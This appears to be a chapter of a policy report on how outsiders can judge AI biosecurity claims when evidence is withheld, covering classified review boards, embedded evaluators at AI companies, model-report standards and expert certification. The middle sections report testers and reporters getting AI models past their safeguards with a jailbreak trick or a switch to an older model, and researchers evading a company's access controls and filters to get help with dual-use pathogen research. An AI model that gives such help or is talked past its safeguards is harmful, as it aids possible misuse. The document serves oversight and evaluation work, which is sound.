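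In December 2011 the board advised the two journals to print the general conclusions and leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The researchers revised their papers. At the end of March 2012 the board met again in private, heard from both teams and received a classified briefing from intelligence officials. It then recommended publishing both papers, unanimously in Kawaoka's case and by 12 votes to 6 in Fouchier's. Both appeared in full within three months.

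The board said that the revised papers would not immediately enable anyone to misuse the research, and that knowing the mutations might help people watching for dangerous strains in nature. Michael Osterholm, a member who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained in a letter to the National Institutes of Health that the organisers had chosen an agenda and speakers that favoured publication. An outsider can't easily tell who was right, because new evidence, a one-sided briefing and fatigue with the controversy could all have produced the same change of advice. The split vote does at least show that a third of the people who knew the details still thought Fouchier's paper too dangerous to print.

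The classified briefing deserves particular suspicion. A board of scientists can judge a virology paper for itself, but it has to rely on intelligence officials to say who might misuse the work. Vogel (2013) studied this controversy in *Expert Knowledge in Intelligence Assessments* and found that American intelligence analysts lacked adequate resources to evaluate such experiments and were badly placed to handle the politics of choosing which technical experts to believe. If the briefing drew on their work, the public was trusting a board that relied on analysts, who relied in turn on other experts. At each step, people can pass on a conclusion without the doubts attached to it, as happened with Curveball's mobile laboratories.

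### What closed rooms do to judgement

Reviewers who work in secret may also get worse at their job. In *Removing Knowledge* (2004), the historian of science Peter Galison argues that secret research escapes the criticism that would have stopped bad ideas early. He says that billions of dollars went to projects such as the nuclear-powered aircraft and the X-ray laser, which could not have survived open international review because their basic assumptions about science and technology were wrong. He also lists a US Navy attack aircraft that cost $2.7 billion and a missile that cost $3.9 billion.

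Galison picked these failures from a long list of secret projects. Plenty of public projects have failed as expensively, and he doesn't compare the failure rates of secret and public projects. The Manhattan Project built a working bomb in secret, though it employed many of the world's best physicists, who could criticise one another. Galison's examples are most relevant to small closed groups. Two inspectors or a dozen board members have few colleagues who can tell them they are wrong, and unlike the makers of an aircraft, they may never find out that their judgement was wrong.

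Galison's description of how secrecy spreads matters more for delegated review. Under American rules, a document takes the highest classification of anything it cites. In 2001 officials made about 261,000 original classification decisions and nearly 33 million derivative ones, about 126 for each original. By default, a reviewer's report becomes as secret as the file it describes, and the people it was meant to inform can't read it. NNSA's list of indicators was useful because somebody had deliberately written it to avoid that rule.

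He also doubts that anyone can make a subject safe by removing individual facts, since facts depend on the theory around them. He compares this to trying to make a picture unreadable by removing its vital pixels one by one. The objection is stronger against a list of worrying conversation topics than against a list of DNA sequences. A company can refuse to make a particular sequence whatever else the customer knows, but a person could approach a forbidden subject through a series of ordinary questions that match no indicator. An NNSA expert reading the whole exchange might see where it was heading when a classifier did not.

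### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside testers such as SecureBio have mostly questioned AI models through a remote connection. Any dangerous answers travel over the internet to the tester's computers, whose security the AI company doesn't control. In an embedded assessment, the evaluators instead work in the company's offices for a time, with much the same access to internal systems, staff and documents as an employee.

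The practice is very new in AI. In March 2026 one person from METR spent three weeks at Anthropic, and in July and August METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident. The heads of both companies have since committed to hosting more assessments, and Anthropic's head has promised a continuing arrangement. Charnock and colleagues note that inspectors already work this way in nuclear power, banking, and food and drug manufacturing.

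Neither visit concerned weapons, but the arrangement suits hazardous material well. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators use company-managed computers in secure rooms, with an escort where necessary, and have lawyers review their notes before leaving. Other industries have similar rules. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work in lockable rooms and can read a bank's systems but not change them, and visitors to some US facilities for classified work must hand over their phones. Under such rules, a biologist could read a model's answers with its safeguards off, ask the staff why they thought a certain answer harmless, and take away only a conclusion.

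She could also follow up on anything surprising, which an enclave or a fixed set of questions would not allow. At OpenAI, the evaluators asked how the company had put together the data they were reading, then requested and got a more complete set. In Libya, by contrast, the two inspectors noticed that nothing the Libyans declared lay more than about 100 kilometres from Tripoli, but without outside information they had no other leads. Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies grant any request for information unless they have a specific reason to refuse, which they should tell the evaluator.

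Working inside a company exposes evaluators to information they don't need for their work. They may overhear a conversation or see a screen, and employees talk more freely in a corridor than in a formal interview. An evaluator who came to check a company's procedures could leave knowing how to get past one of the hardest steps in an attack, without anyone having decided that she should. Separate rooms, narrow permissions and vetting reduce the chance of this, although deciding who should pass vetting is difficult. Charnock and colleagues would also make evaluators wait before joining a competitor, as some American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they have supervised. A waiting period protects trade secrets, but it doesn't address knowledge that stays dangerous for decades.

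The first two visits were also small. At OpenAI, the evaluators couldn't question the model involved in the incident. They also had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Six days with incomplete access is closer to the inspectors' single day with the Libyan drawings than to the years nuclear inspectors spent in Iraq.

For the ministry's analyst, the most useful thing about an embedded evaluator may be that she can ask them questions. She can't learn from a published score whether a model's unfiltered advice would get an untrained person past the step where most fail. An evaluator who has read that advice and knows the step could answer "probably not" and say how sure they were. The analyst would still want to know who had given the evaluator access, what the company had refused to show and whether a second evaluator agreed.

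## How can outsiders check a claim when its evidence is withheld?

Few people who have to judge AI risk can question an evaluator who has worked inside an AI company. The health ministry's analyst will more often have a newspaper article or a company's own report that describes a danger but leaves out the details, and she has to decide how much to believe from what remains. In two public cases from 2026, the published information gave the claims some support, but less than the headlines suggested.

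### Transcripts in a newspaper

The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) draws on more than a dozen chatbot conversations about biological attacks. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the US government, tested a model for an AI company before its release. He said that one evening in the summer of 2025, the model gave him information on how to make a notorious pathogen resist treatment and how to release it, including answers to questions he hadn't thought to ask. He asked the newspaper to leave out the pathogen's name and other specifics, and a confidentiality agreement prevented him from naming the model. The company added some safeguards after his test, but he thought they were insufficient.

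Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, shared conversations with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. He withheld others because he thought they were too dangerous. Another scientist, who asked to remain anonymous, had received 8,000 words of instructions for making a virus that once caused a pandemic. He said the instructions weren't entirely accurate but could still have significantly helped a malicious person.

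The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven specialists in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. The companies replied that the chats were not detailed enough to let anyone cause harm. Google said its own biologists had found only public and harmless information in the Gemini chats, which came from an earlier model.

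A reader can reasonably conclude that people could get several leading models to discuss attacks in detail. The transcripts came from more than one scientist, outside specialists read them, and the companies disputed the value of the answers but not that their models had written them. Reporters also tested the models themselves. They used a standard trick to get past ChatGPT's safeguards, and it discussed details of a lethal virus. When they asked Claude about a threat to crops, it refused and suggested switching to an older version, which answered. Anthropic said it had set this up deliberately because older models were less likely to provide harmful information.

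The article doesn't show how often models behave this way. The scientists were looking for alarming answers, and the reader doesn't know how many refusals they got first. If a model gave a dangerous answer to one request in a thousand, a tester who made 3,000 requests would have a 95% chance of getting at least one. A single such answer could matter a great deal, but an analyst could use the rate to judge whether an ordinary attacker is likely to get one.

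Readers also can't tell whether the advice would work, or whether it was better than what a search engine would find. That comparison was also missing from the evidence in the "Propaganda or Science" dispute of 2023. Specialists who read the transcripts could judge whether the advice would work, but Google's biologists disagreed with the scientists who had raised concerns, and the public can't tell who is right. The newspaper could have partly addressed this by asking all seven specialists to score each transcript for accuracy and usefulness, without telling them which company's model had produced it or how the others had scored it. It could then have published the scores while withholding the transcripts.

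Relman's story is harder to use than Esvelt's transcripts. He is a well-qualified witness, but the company is unnamed, so outsiders cannot ask for its side. The analyst might treat his account as a good reason to ask every developer how it handled similar findings, but as weak evidence about any one model.

### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which researchers used Claude, the company's own model, for work that could support the development of biological weapons. The researchers had evaded controls that keep people in certain countries from using Anthropic's models.

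| Subject of the research | What happened on Claude |
|---|---|
| Making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity | A filter blocked the first requests, but Claude later helped edit the research |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Filters confined the researcher to weaker models for weeks of planning and analysis |
| How relatives of smallpox disable immune defences | Claude drafted a full grant application in about an hour |
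| A catalogue of animal venoms and software to optimise toxins | The work went ahead largely unimpeded |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | The work went ahead largely unimpeded |

The headline of Volz's article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, suggests more success than the company claimed. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but it reported that its filters let through most of the work in three of the five cases, because the filters target known weapons and the research had plausible medical uses. A reader can learn this from the original report, without any restricted information.

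Anthropic named some of the viruses but withheld the institutions, the countries, and the specific agents and techniques. It explained that the people involved were working scientists, that it wasn't claiming they intended harm, and that identifying them could put them at risk. So part of the missing information has nothing to do with how to make a weapon, yet it is what an outside specialist would most want to know.

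In *Anthropic report*, Gounder (2026) asked Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, whether Anthropic had caught a weapons programme. Koblentz said nobody could tell from the published cases. He would need to look at each researcher's publications, the institution, its funding and any other evidence that the country had such a programme. Researchers who hid from Anthropic could be doing secret military work, or they could want the best available tool for their careers. Another expert, who asked not to be named, thought the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers seeking the same help as their American and European counterparts.

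Two former US officials, Andrew Weber and Susan Monarez, reviewed the report before its release. Weber told Volz that it contained examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Weber went further than Anthropic, whose head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, said the company didn't know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon. Volz doesn't say whether either reviewer saw the conversations behind the report, so they may have read only the report itself.

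The analyst can reasonably conclude that scientists, some of them with state or military connections, went to some trouble to use Claude for research with both medical and military applications. Anthropic can see accounts and messages, so it is well placed to know this. She shouldn't conclude that Anthropic found a weapons programme, or that Claude brought anyone close to a weapon. The company says the cases are not evidence of imminent threats. It estimates that Claude gave the bird flu researcher mostly clerical help, but outsiders can't check that estimate.

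Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for misuse. Gounder points out that the company didn't say how many. That number would have helped her judge whether the problem was rare (two in 35, say) or common (15 in 35), and it would have been of no use to an attacker.

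### The STREAM standard

AI companies usually publish their safety tests in a model report, also called a system card. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what those reports should contain about chemical and biological tests. It draws on consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers written tests that a model answers. Trials with novices and open-ended probing like Relman's would need further rules.

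The standard has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What the company should publish |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which threat model the test informs, what score would be worrying or reassuring, and a sample question with an answer |
| Construction and scoring | 9 | How many questions there were, what form they took, who wrote the answer key and how markers worked |
| Getting the best from the model | 3 | Which version it tested, which safeguards were on and how hard testers tried |
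| The model's performance | 3 | Scores, margins of error, number of runs and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How human experts did and under what conditions, or why there is no such comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, what to expect in the next few months, how long staff had to consider the results and whether they disagreed |

Some criteria are alternatives, so at most 23 usually apply to a given test. For instance, a company that uses people to mark answers doesn't have to describe an AI grader. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point if it meets only a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. The information has to be in the report itself, because readers can easily miss details they must collect from several other papers.

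McCaslin and colleagues let companies withhold hazardous details in two main ways. A company can black out parts of a sample question, as long as readers can still see how difficult it is. Their example leaves out the name of the pathogen and the modification, along with more than 1,000 words of the answer, but readers can still tell that the question required a complete laboratory procedure and was about average in difficulty. A company can also show other sensitive details, such as ways to get past safeguards, to an independent party like a government AI security institute. That party then adds a statement to the report about what it saw.

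This is a small-scale version of delegated review, and readers still depend on the third party's competence and independence. But if the number of questions, the scores and the baseline are public, readers only have to trust the third party about what the questions contain.

A company could earn a full score by describing its tests well, even if the tests were poor or the model is unsafe.

### One result, reported twice

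Suppose a company gives a model 200 written questions about why laboratory experiments fail. Before the test, the company decides that a score of 60% would be worrying. The model scores 58% without tools and 67% when it can search the web.

A poor report of this test might state only that the model scored 58% on expert-written biology questions, below the company's threshold for concern, and that the company is withholding further details for security reasons. A good report could be more informative while protecting the same secrets.

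| What the analyst wants to know | Poor report | Good report |
|---|---|---|
| Which threat is this about? | Biological threats | Novices with a science degree and little money who try to make a known pathogen |
| What were the questions like? | Expert-written | 200 open questions, and one typical example with the pathogen and technique blacked out |
| Who marked the answers? | Not stated | Six biologists, two for each answer, who didn't know whether a person or a model had written it and agreed 91% of the time |
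| What was tested? | "The model" | The model with its safeguards off, with and without web search |
| How did it do? | 58% | 58% without search (95% interval 51% to 65%) and 67% with it (60% to 74%) |
| How do people do? | Not stated | 20 virologists with internet access but no AI averaged 55% |
| What follows? | The model is below the threshold | The company can't rule out that the model is above the threshold, so it adds safeguards |
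| What would have changed that? | Not stated | Both intervals lying entirely below 60% |

The poor report makes the model sound safe, although the model did about as well as virologists and passed the threshold when it could search the web. The number of questions also matters, because the analyst can use it to calculate the margin of error. For a score of 58%, the margin is about seven percentage points with 200 questions (1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 / 200) ≈ 0.068). With 50 questions it would be nearly 14 points, so a score two points below the threshold would be very weak evidence that the model falls short of it.

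Neither version names a pathogen or explains a technique. An attacker could learn from the good report that web search helps, but would probably have tried that anyway. If the company also had a score for each laboratory technique, publishing those scores would show an attacker where the model was most useful. They should go to the third party instead, which could also read all 200 questions and confirm that the published example is typical. RAND's framework for publishing its own research would allow a similar division, with the result public and the hazardous parts withheld.

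The analyst might still disagree with the good report, perhaps because she thinks 20 virologists are too few or doubts that written questions test practical work well. But she could explain her objection and the company could answer it. She couldn't do this with the poor report because it doesn't include any details she could dispute.

### What companies left out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied the standard to three reports from the previous spring, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports were among the most detailed then available.

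Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, including eight that were met in full. No report met the other seven. Individual tests met fewer. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of o3 and eight of 22 for another. Anthropic's best was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was five of 19. None of the companies gave a sample question, a full account of how it had tried to get the best performance from its model, or a specific result that would have overturned its conclusion.

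Some of the omissions changed what a reader would think. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so the reader could see that it had improved but not whether it was good. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from published papers. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three. (On one test the experts had answered a harder version, so the comparison isn't exact.)

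OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on an early form of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which the model had to pick one correct answer from a list. This suggested no progress. When SecureBio tested both models on a harder version, in which they had to find every correct statement, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format but not how it might affect the result. SecureBio's recommended method came out after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI can hardly be faulted for not using it.

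Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without giving an example. Readers can't tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan, which would be very different findings. OpenAI had already published partly redacted questions in 2024, so companies knew that they could publish redacted examples.

Reed and colleagues marked the reports against a standard that they had helped to write and that didn't exist when the companies published. They reduced the risk of bias by discussing their marks as a group and sending them to the companies for comment. Their results show what was missing from the reports in spring 2025, but not whether anyone meant to hide it.

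### Do information hazards explain the gaps?

In June 2025, the research group Epoch AI reviewed eight AI developers' tests for biological risk in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025). It found no information about such tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Anthropic reported ten tests for Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI reported four for o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini. Google DeepMind and Meta reported less.

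Their clearest example of a puzzling omission comes from Anthropic, the most forthcoming of the eight. In its trial of plans for acquiring a biological weapon, people with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was five times that score, or 125%. If scores couldn't go above 100%, no model could have crossed the threshold. Anthropic may have used a different scale, but it didn't publish the range of possible scores.

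Ho and Berg accept that companies have good reasons to hide a marking guide for such a task. But they think information hazards are "unlikely to be the full story", because companies also omit important details that seem harmless, such as the range of scores or who did the testing. They add that developers have an incentive to test or report too little, since finding a danger creates extra work and delay.

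The omissions that Reed and colleagues found support this suspicion. Repeating experts' scores from a published paper isn't an information hazard, and neither is outlining the result that would have changed a company's mind.

Poor reporting is evidently common even where there is nothing dangerous to hide, which suggests that fear of helping attackers isn't the main reason for it. If it were, companies should report their mathematics and programming tests much more fully than their tests on dangerous subjects. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results from AI tests of all kinds and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting that another researcher would need to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported the same kind of result, outsiders supplied these settings 16.6% of the time and developers never did.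 Some of the missing settings may have been available in documents that the audit didn't capture.

Companies have other reasons for leaving things out, some of them legitimate. Publishing test questions can spoil the test, because the next model may learn the answers in training. Prompting methods can be commercially valuable, and some would help people evade safeguards. Export controls can make it difficult to recruit experts for a comparison. Safety staff often work to a tight release schedule without anyone to tell them what outsiders need.

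Ho and Berg are probably right that information hazards explain only part of the secrecy, but that doesn't mean companies are concealing bad news. Anthropic activated stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out a serious risk, which is an odd thing to announce if the aim is to look safe. Ho and Berg thought the decision was largely justified. The four silent companies are harder to assess, because an outsider can't tell whether they ran tests without publishing them or didn't run any.

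McCaslin and colleagues cite cases from other industries as a reason not to rely on companies' good faith. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests for its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck obscured evidence of heart risks from its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Both did so without an information hazard as an excuse. That excuse makes a bad result easier to hide, so when a company cites security as its reason for withholding evidence, the analyst should ask which detail would help an attacker, and how.

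### Reports from 2026

Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed. Some documents from 2026 include items that were missing a year earlier. In a risk report early that year, Anthropic used two separate threat models for chemical and biological weapons, one of them for new kinds of weapon. The report had sections on capabilities, safeguards and what the company expected next. Reflection AI warned readers that its trial of Beam was small and contained an outlier. These are individual examples, and only a new count against the same criteria could show whether the industry has improved.

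Outside testers have also set clearer rules about secrecy. SecureBio publishes its own reports alongside those of the developers, so that a company can't quote its findings out of context. Developers see these reports in advance and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but not unfavourable results. SecureBio decides which biological details are hazardous partly by consulting BioTIER, the published scheme for what models should refuse to discuss. When it removes something, it states whether the omission affects its conclusions. An analyst can then weigh the published evidence on its merits or, if the omission does matter, know how much she is taking on trust.

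METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* takes a similar approach to the risk from AI systems that do AI research. Its reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a risk report, and they asked the company more than two dozen questions. They try to mark each place where a conclusion depends on something the public can't see. Evaluators who spend time inside a company, as in the embedded assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI, could do the same.

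The claims are also changing. When models performed worse than experts, a company could argue that its model was too weak to help an attacker, and a low score on an easy test was good evidence for that. Models now outscore experts on many such tests, so companies rely more on arguing that their safeguards will stop people from getting that help. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a 2026 report from the research organisation GovAI, warns that there is no agreed way to judge whether those safeguards work.

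Evidence about safeguards is riskier to publish than a test score, because a description of how testers got past a filter also helps attackers. But a company can still report how many people tried, how many hours they spent, how often they succeeded and whether the same methods worked after it fixed the safeguards. It can give the methods themselves to a third party. Without such numbers, a company's statement that its safeguards are strong is no easier to check than Relman's account of the night they failed.

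### What companies can nearly always publish

The analyst can ask for six things before she accepts that security prevents a company from explaining its conclusion:

- **The threat model in outline.** This means who the attacker is, what training and money they have and what they are trying to do. The company can leave out the hardest steps if they aren't widely known.
- **Sample sizes.** These include the number of questions, participants and repeated runs, and how many requests the model refused.
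- **Baselines.** The company should give the scores of experts, or of novices without AI, and the time and resources they had.
- **Scoring.** Readers need the range of possible scores, what earned a mark, who did the marking and how often markers agreed. The answer key can stay private.
- **Forecasts made in advance.** If a prediction or threshold is itself sensitive, the company can lodge it with an outside body before the test and publish the date.
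- **What result would have changed the conclusion.** A company that can't name one hasn't shown that its test could have found a danger.

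## How is expertise in sensitive areas tested and certified?

Even when a company publishes all six of these things, specialists can disagree about what they mean. Suppose the health ministry's analyst consults two biosecurity specialists, Osman and Keller, who have both read the restricted test results for a new AI model. Osman says the model would help many more novices make a dangerous virus. Keller says it would make little difference. Neither is allowed to tell her why, so she has to judge which is more likely to be right.

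The philosopher Alvin Goldman asks in *Experts* (2001) how a layperson can choose between rival experts without becoming one. He defines an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply them to new questions, whatever their reputation. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and track records. Secrecy weakens all five to some extent.

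### Choosing between Osman and Keller

Most of what experts say in support of their views is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a layperson can't check whether it is true. She can still watch how a debate goes. If Osman has an answer to each of Keller's points and Keller has none to Osman's, that is some evidence that Osman knows more, even if she can't judge the answers themselves. (Goldman gives much less weight to quick, smooth replies, because a well-coached speaker can produce them without knowing much.)

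Secrecy removes most of this evidence. When Keller says "I can't discuss that", he may have an excellent answer or none. The ministry could ask someone with access to hear the two men argue in private and then report how many points each left unanswered, without disclosing anything about the virus.

Five of Osman's colleagues may also agree with him, but Goldman uses probability to show that their support could add no evidence. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the experts would be to call the model dangerous if it were than if it weren't. Suppose Osman would call it dangerous 80% of the time if it were and 40% of the time if it weren't. The ratio is two to one, so if he calls it dangerous, an analyst who thought there was a 50% chance of danger should raise that to about 67%.

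Suppose a colleague now agrees with him. If she would agree 90% of the time when he is right but only 45% of the time when he is wrong, the combined ratio is four to one, and the analyst should move to 80%. If she would agree 90% of the time whether he is right or wrong, the analyst should stay at 67%, no matter how many such colleagues agree. Goldman's extreme case is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes.

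The few people who can read a restricted file often work together and hear the same briefings, so they may be following others' views more than judging independently. The analyst can't read their reasoning to check, but she can ask each of them whether they formed a view before hearing Osman's, and whether they read the raw results or a summary.

Goldman says credentials also depend partly on agreement, because examiners pass candidates who have learned what they consider the field's basic facts and methods. Osman's doctorate in virology is public and easy to check, but his examiners never tested whether he could predict what a novice would do with an AI model. His ten years of secret work may be more relevant, but she has no way to assess them.

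An outsider can often learn about an expert's interests more easily. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs. In that study, 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap could reflect which drugs the companies chose to study. In the analyst's case, Keller might consult for the developer while Osman's institute raises money by warning about AI, so the analyst can't just choose the expert with nothing to gain. Confidentiality agreements can also hide a connection, as when David Relman couldn't name the company whose model he had tested.

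Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. In 2000, only someone with astronomical knowledge could say whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A person who keeps getting such questions right must know something that other people don't. Once a layperson has identified a few real experts this way, she can give some credit to the people they trained and the colleagues they recommend.

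Often no one can check a secret assessment against an outcome, because the prediction stays in a restricted file and the attack it concerns will probably never happen. Public forecasts of harmless laboratory trials can supply part of the missing record, but few specialists have made enough of them for anyone to compare their accuracy.

A layperson also needs some expertise to use Goldman's evidence well, because it is easy to count unanswered points but may be hard to tell an answer from an evasion. Alternatively, people who know the subject can set a test, so that outsiders only have to read the result.

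### What a security clearance tests

Officials granted Osman and Keller their security clearances without asking what either man knew about viruses, though the clearances can make them sound like authorities.

In the United States, the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017) set out the criteria for access to classified information. The 13 headings include allegiance, foreign influence, money, alcohol, drugs, criminal conduct and past handling of protected information, but none covers knowledge of a subject. The same criteria apply to civil servants, soldiers, contractors and expert consultants. Officials can't test loyalty directly, so they look for signs that it is lacking. They weigh a person's whole history and resolve any doubt in favour of national security.

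Laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens vet their staff in a similar way. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* suggests that they review where people have lived and worked, their criminal records, their qualifications and what referees say about their honesty and stability. Referees may discuss technical competence "if relevant". The program says the purpose is to reduce the risk that someone with authorised access will misuse a pathogen or help someone else do so.

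These are sensible things to check before giving someone a dangerous file or virus, but a person can pass the checks and know nothing about the subject. The criteria may also make it harder to clear some of the best-qualified people, because close foreign contacts can count against an applicant and virologists often work with colleagues abroad. A ministry that recruits advisers only from people who already have clearances is choosing from a group that nobody selected for knowledge, and it may miss leading virologists.

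### Seven chemicals in a sample

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, tests knowledge directly. It relies on laboratories worldwide to analyse samples from inspections and from investigations of alleged attacks. To do this work, a laboratory must meet an international quality standard and pass regular proficiency tests, according to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*.

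For each test, an experienced laboratory adds chemicals related to weapons to ordinary materials such as soil or water. The participants don't know which chemicals were added or how many. They have to identify them and support each identification with data, and another experienced laboratory helps evaluate their reports. The 58th test had seven chemicals to find, and its results, which OPCW (2026) published in March, name every laboratory and give its marks.

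| Rating | Chemicals identified with sufficient data | Regular participants |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 12 |
| B | 6 | 8 |
| C | 4 or 5 | 3 |
| D | 0 or 1 | 2 |

Seven of the eight laboratories with a B named all seven chemicals but lacked sufficient data for one. Another laboratory named all seven but scored zero because it hadn't adequately supported any of its answers. A correct conclusion earns no credit in this test unless the evaluators can check the evidence for it. What Osman and Keller have told the ministry would also score zero by that standard, because it doesn't come with evidence that evaluators could check.

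According to OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026), a laboratory needs three A's, or two A's and a B, in its last three tests, and must normally take part at least once a year. The three-test rule is good at separating consistent laboratories from lucky ones. A laboratory with a 48% chance of an A and a 32% chance of a B on each test, the overall rates in the 58th test, would satisfy the rule only about a third of the time. A laboratory with a 90% chance of an A and a 10% chance of a B would satisfy it about 97% of the time.

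Laboratories can also lose their status. In March 2026 there were 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries, but four were temporarily suspended and couldn't receive real samples. Any laboratory that makes an error must explain what caused it and what it has done to fix it before entering the next test. A cleared adviser who misjudges a biological threat seldom faces a similar suspension or has to account for the error in this way.

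The OPCW doesn't disclose which laboratories contribute to a particular investigation, and all of them sign strict confidentiality agreements. The public can know that the chemists behind a finding are competent without knowing who they were or seeing all the material they examined.

The ministry could test Osman and Keller on the same principle. An examiner could give each of them 40 answers that an AI model has written about harmless viruses. Twenty would be sound, and the other 20 would each contain a mistake that would ruin the experiment. Someone who guessed would judge about 20 correctly and have about a one-in-900 chance of getting 30 or more right. If Osman got 34 and Keller 22, the analyst would have a good reason to prefer Osman's view of whether the model's advice works, without having to read any of the answers herself.

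The examiner could take some questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, but would have to keep both men away from the answers and from AI models that could supply them. A good score would still show only that Osman can recognise bad laboratory advice. The OPCW can test chemists so well because the people who prepared the sample already know what it contains. Nobody knows how likely an attack is, so no examiner can mark Osman's estimate in the same way.

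### A day of breaking in

Some practical exams in computer security deliberately expose candidates to methods of attack. OffSec, a company that trains people to test computer systems by attacking them, gives each candidate 23 hours and 45 minutes to break into a small network of machines. The company builds weaknesses into the machines, and candidates prove they got in by retrieving files hidden on them.

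Three separate machines are worth 20 points each, and a connected set of three is worth 40. Candidates need 70 of the 100 points to pass. They then have another 24 hours to submit a report that would let a competent reader repeat every attack step by step. As in the chemical tests, someone who gets the right result without adequate documentation can score zero. An invigilator watches candidates, and the rules ban AI chatbots and tools that find and exploit weaknesses automatically.

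OffSec's exam is much closer to the job than a written exam about hacking would be. But it bans AI, so employers learn how well candidates work without help they may use every day. OffSec also requires no prerequisites. Unlike a security clearance, the certificate shows that someone has the skill to break into computers, not whether they should be trusted to do so.

Computer security can train people this way because practice does little damage. An OffSec candidate who breaks a machine can restore it to its original state, up to 24 times before he has to reset the limit, but an outbreak can't be undone this way. Software flaws are also easier to fix than gaps in the defences against disease. Attackers probe computers constantly, so defenders who avoided learning their methods would know less than they do. Biological attacks have been rare, so there is much less to learn from studying attackers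 and more reason to worry about teaching the first capable attacker.

The contrast isn't absolute, since biologists who study dangerous pathogens do handle them in secure laboratories, and security researchers usually give a company time to fix a serious flaw before they publish it. The case for open practice is also weaker for systems that can't be repaired quickly, such as old equipment in hospitals and power stations. An attack on those systems could kill people, and detailed instructions for one would be harm information, just as a method for growing a virus would be.

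Biology could still use the same exam format. Trainers could have candidates find the weaknesses in an invented screening system for DNA orders, or work out why a harmless experiment failed, and then write up their reasoning. This would test some of the same skills without teaching anyone how to carry out an attack.

### Understanding what you haven't seen

The ministry's analyst has to give sound advice that depends partly on facts other people know. She doesn't need to pass a virology exam or break into a computer. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) describes a method for assessing this kind of understanding.

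Companies support decisions about AI with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, but Barrett and colleagues worry that people now write them under time pressure and with the help of AI, so a document can be coherent even when nobody understands the system. They would therefore have the decision-maker write a separate statement arguing that her own understanding is good enough for that decision.

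The statement covers four "objects of understanding". In the table below, the middle column restates each definition in plainer words, and the last column applies it to the analyst, who has to advise whether the minister should press for stronger safeguards on a new model.

| Object | What the person must understand | The analyst's case |
|---|---|---|
| Safety justification | The argument and evidence that the system is safe | The company's case that its model won't get novices past the hardest steps |
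| System in context | The system and its surroundings | The model, its safeguards, its users and the tools it can reach |
| Decision in frame | What the decision is for and what happens if it is wrong | What the minister can demand, and the cost of acting needlessly or too late |
| Choice of frame | Why this is the right decision to be making | Why she is judging this model alone, when attackers might download another |

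An expert can give bad advice by framing the question badly, even if the rest of her analysis is correct. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, she could understand a new one perfectly and still give a minister useless advice by assessing its risks without considering what is already available.

She then has to show five capabilities for each object. Applied to the company's safety justification, they might look like this:

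- **Reason.** She can trace how the company gets from novices' test results to its conclusion, and which assumptions matter most.
- **Explain.** She can put the argument to the minister in her own words and defend it without help from an AI model.
- **Predict.** She can say how her advice would change if the hardest step turned out to be obtaining materials instead of laboratory skill.
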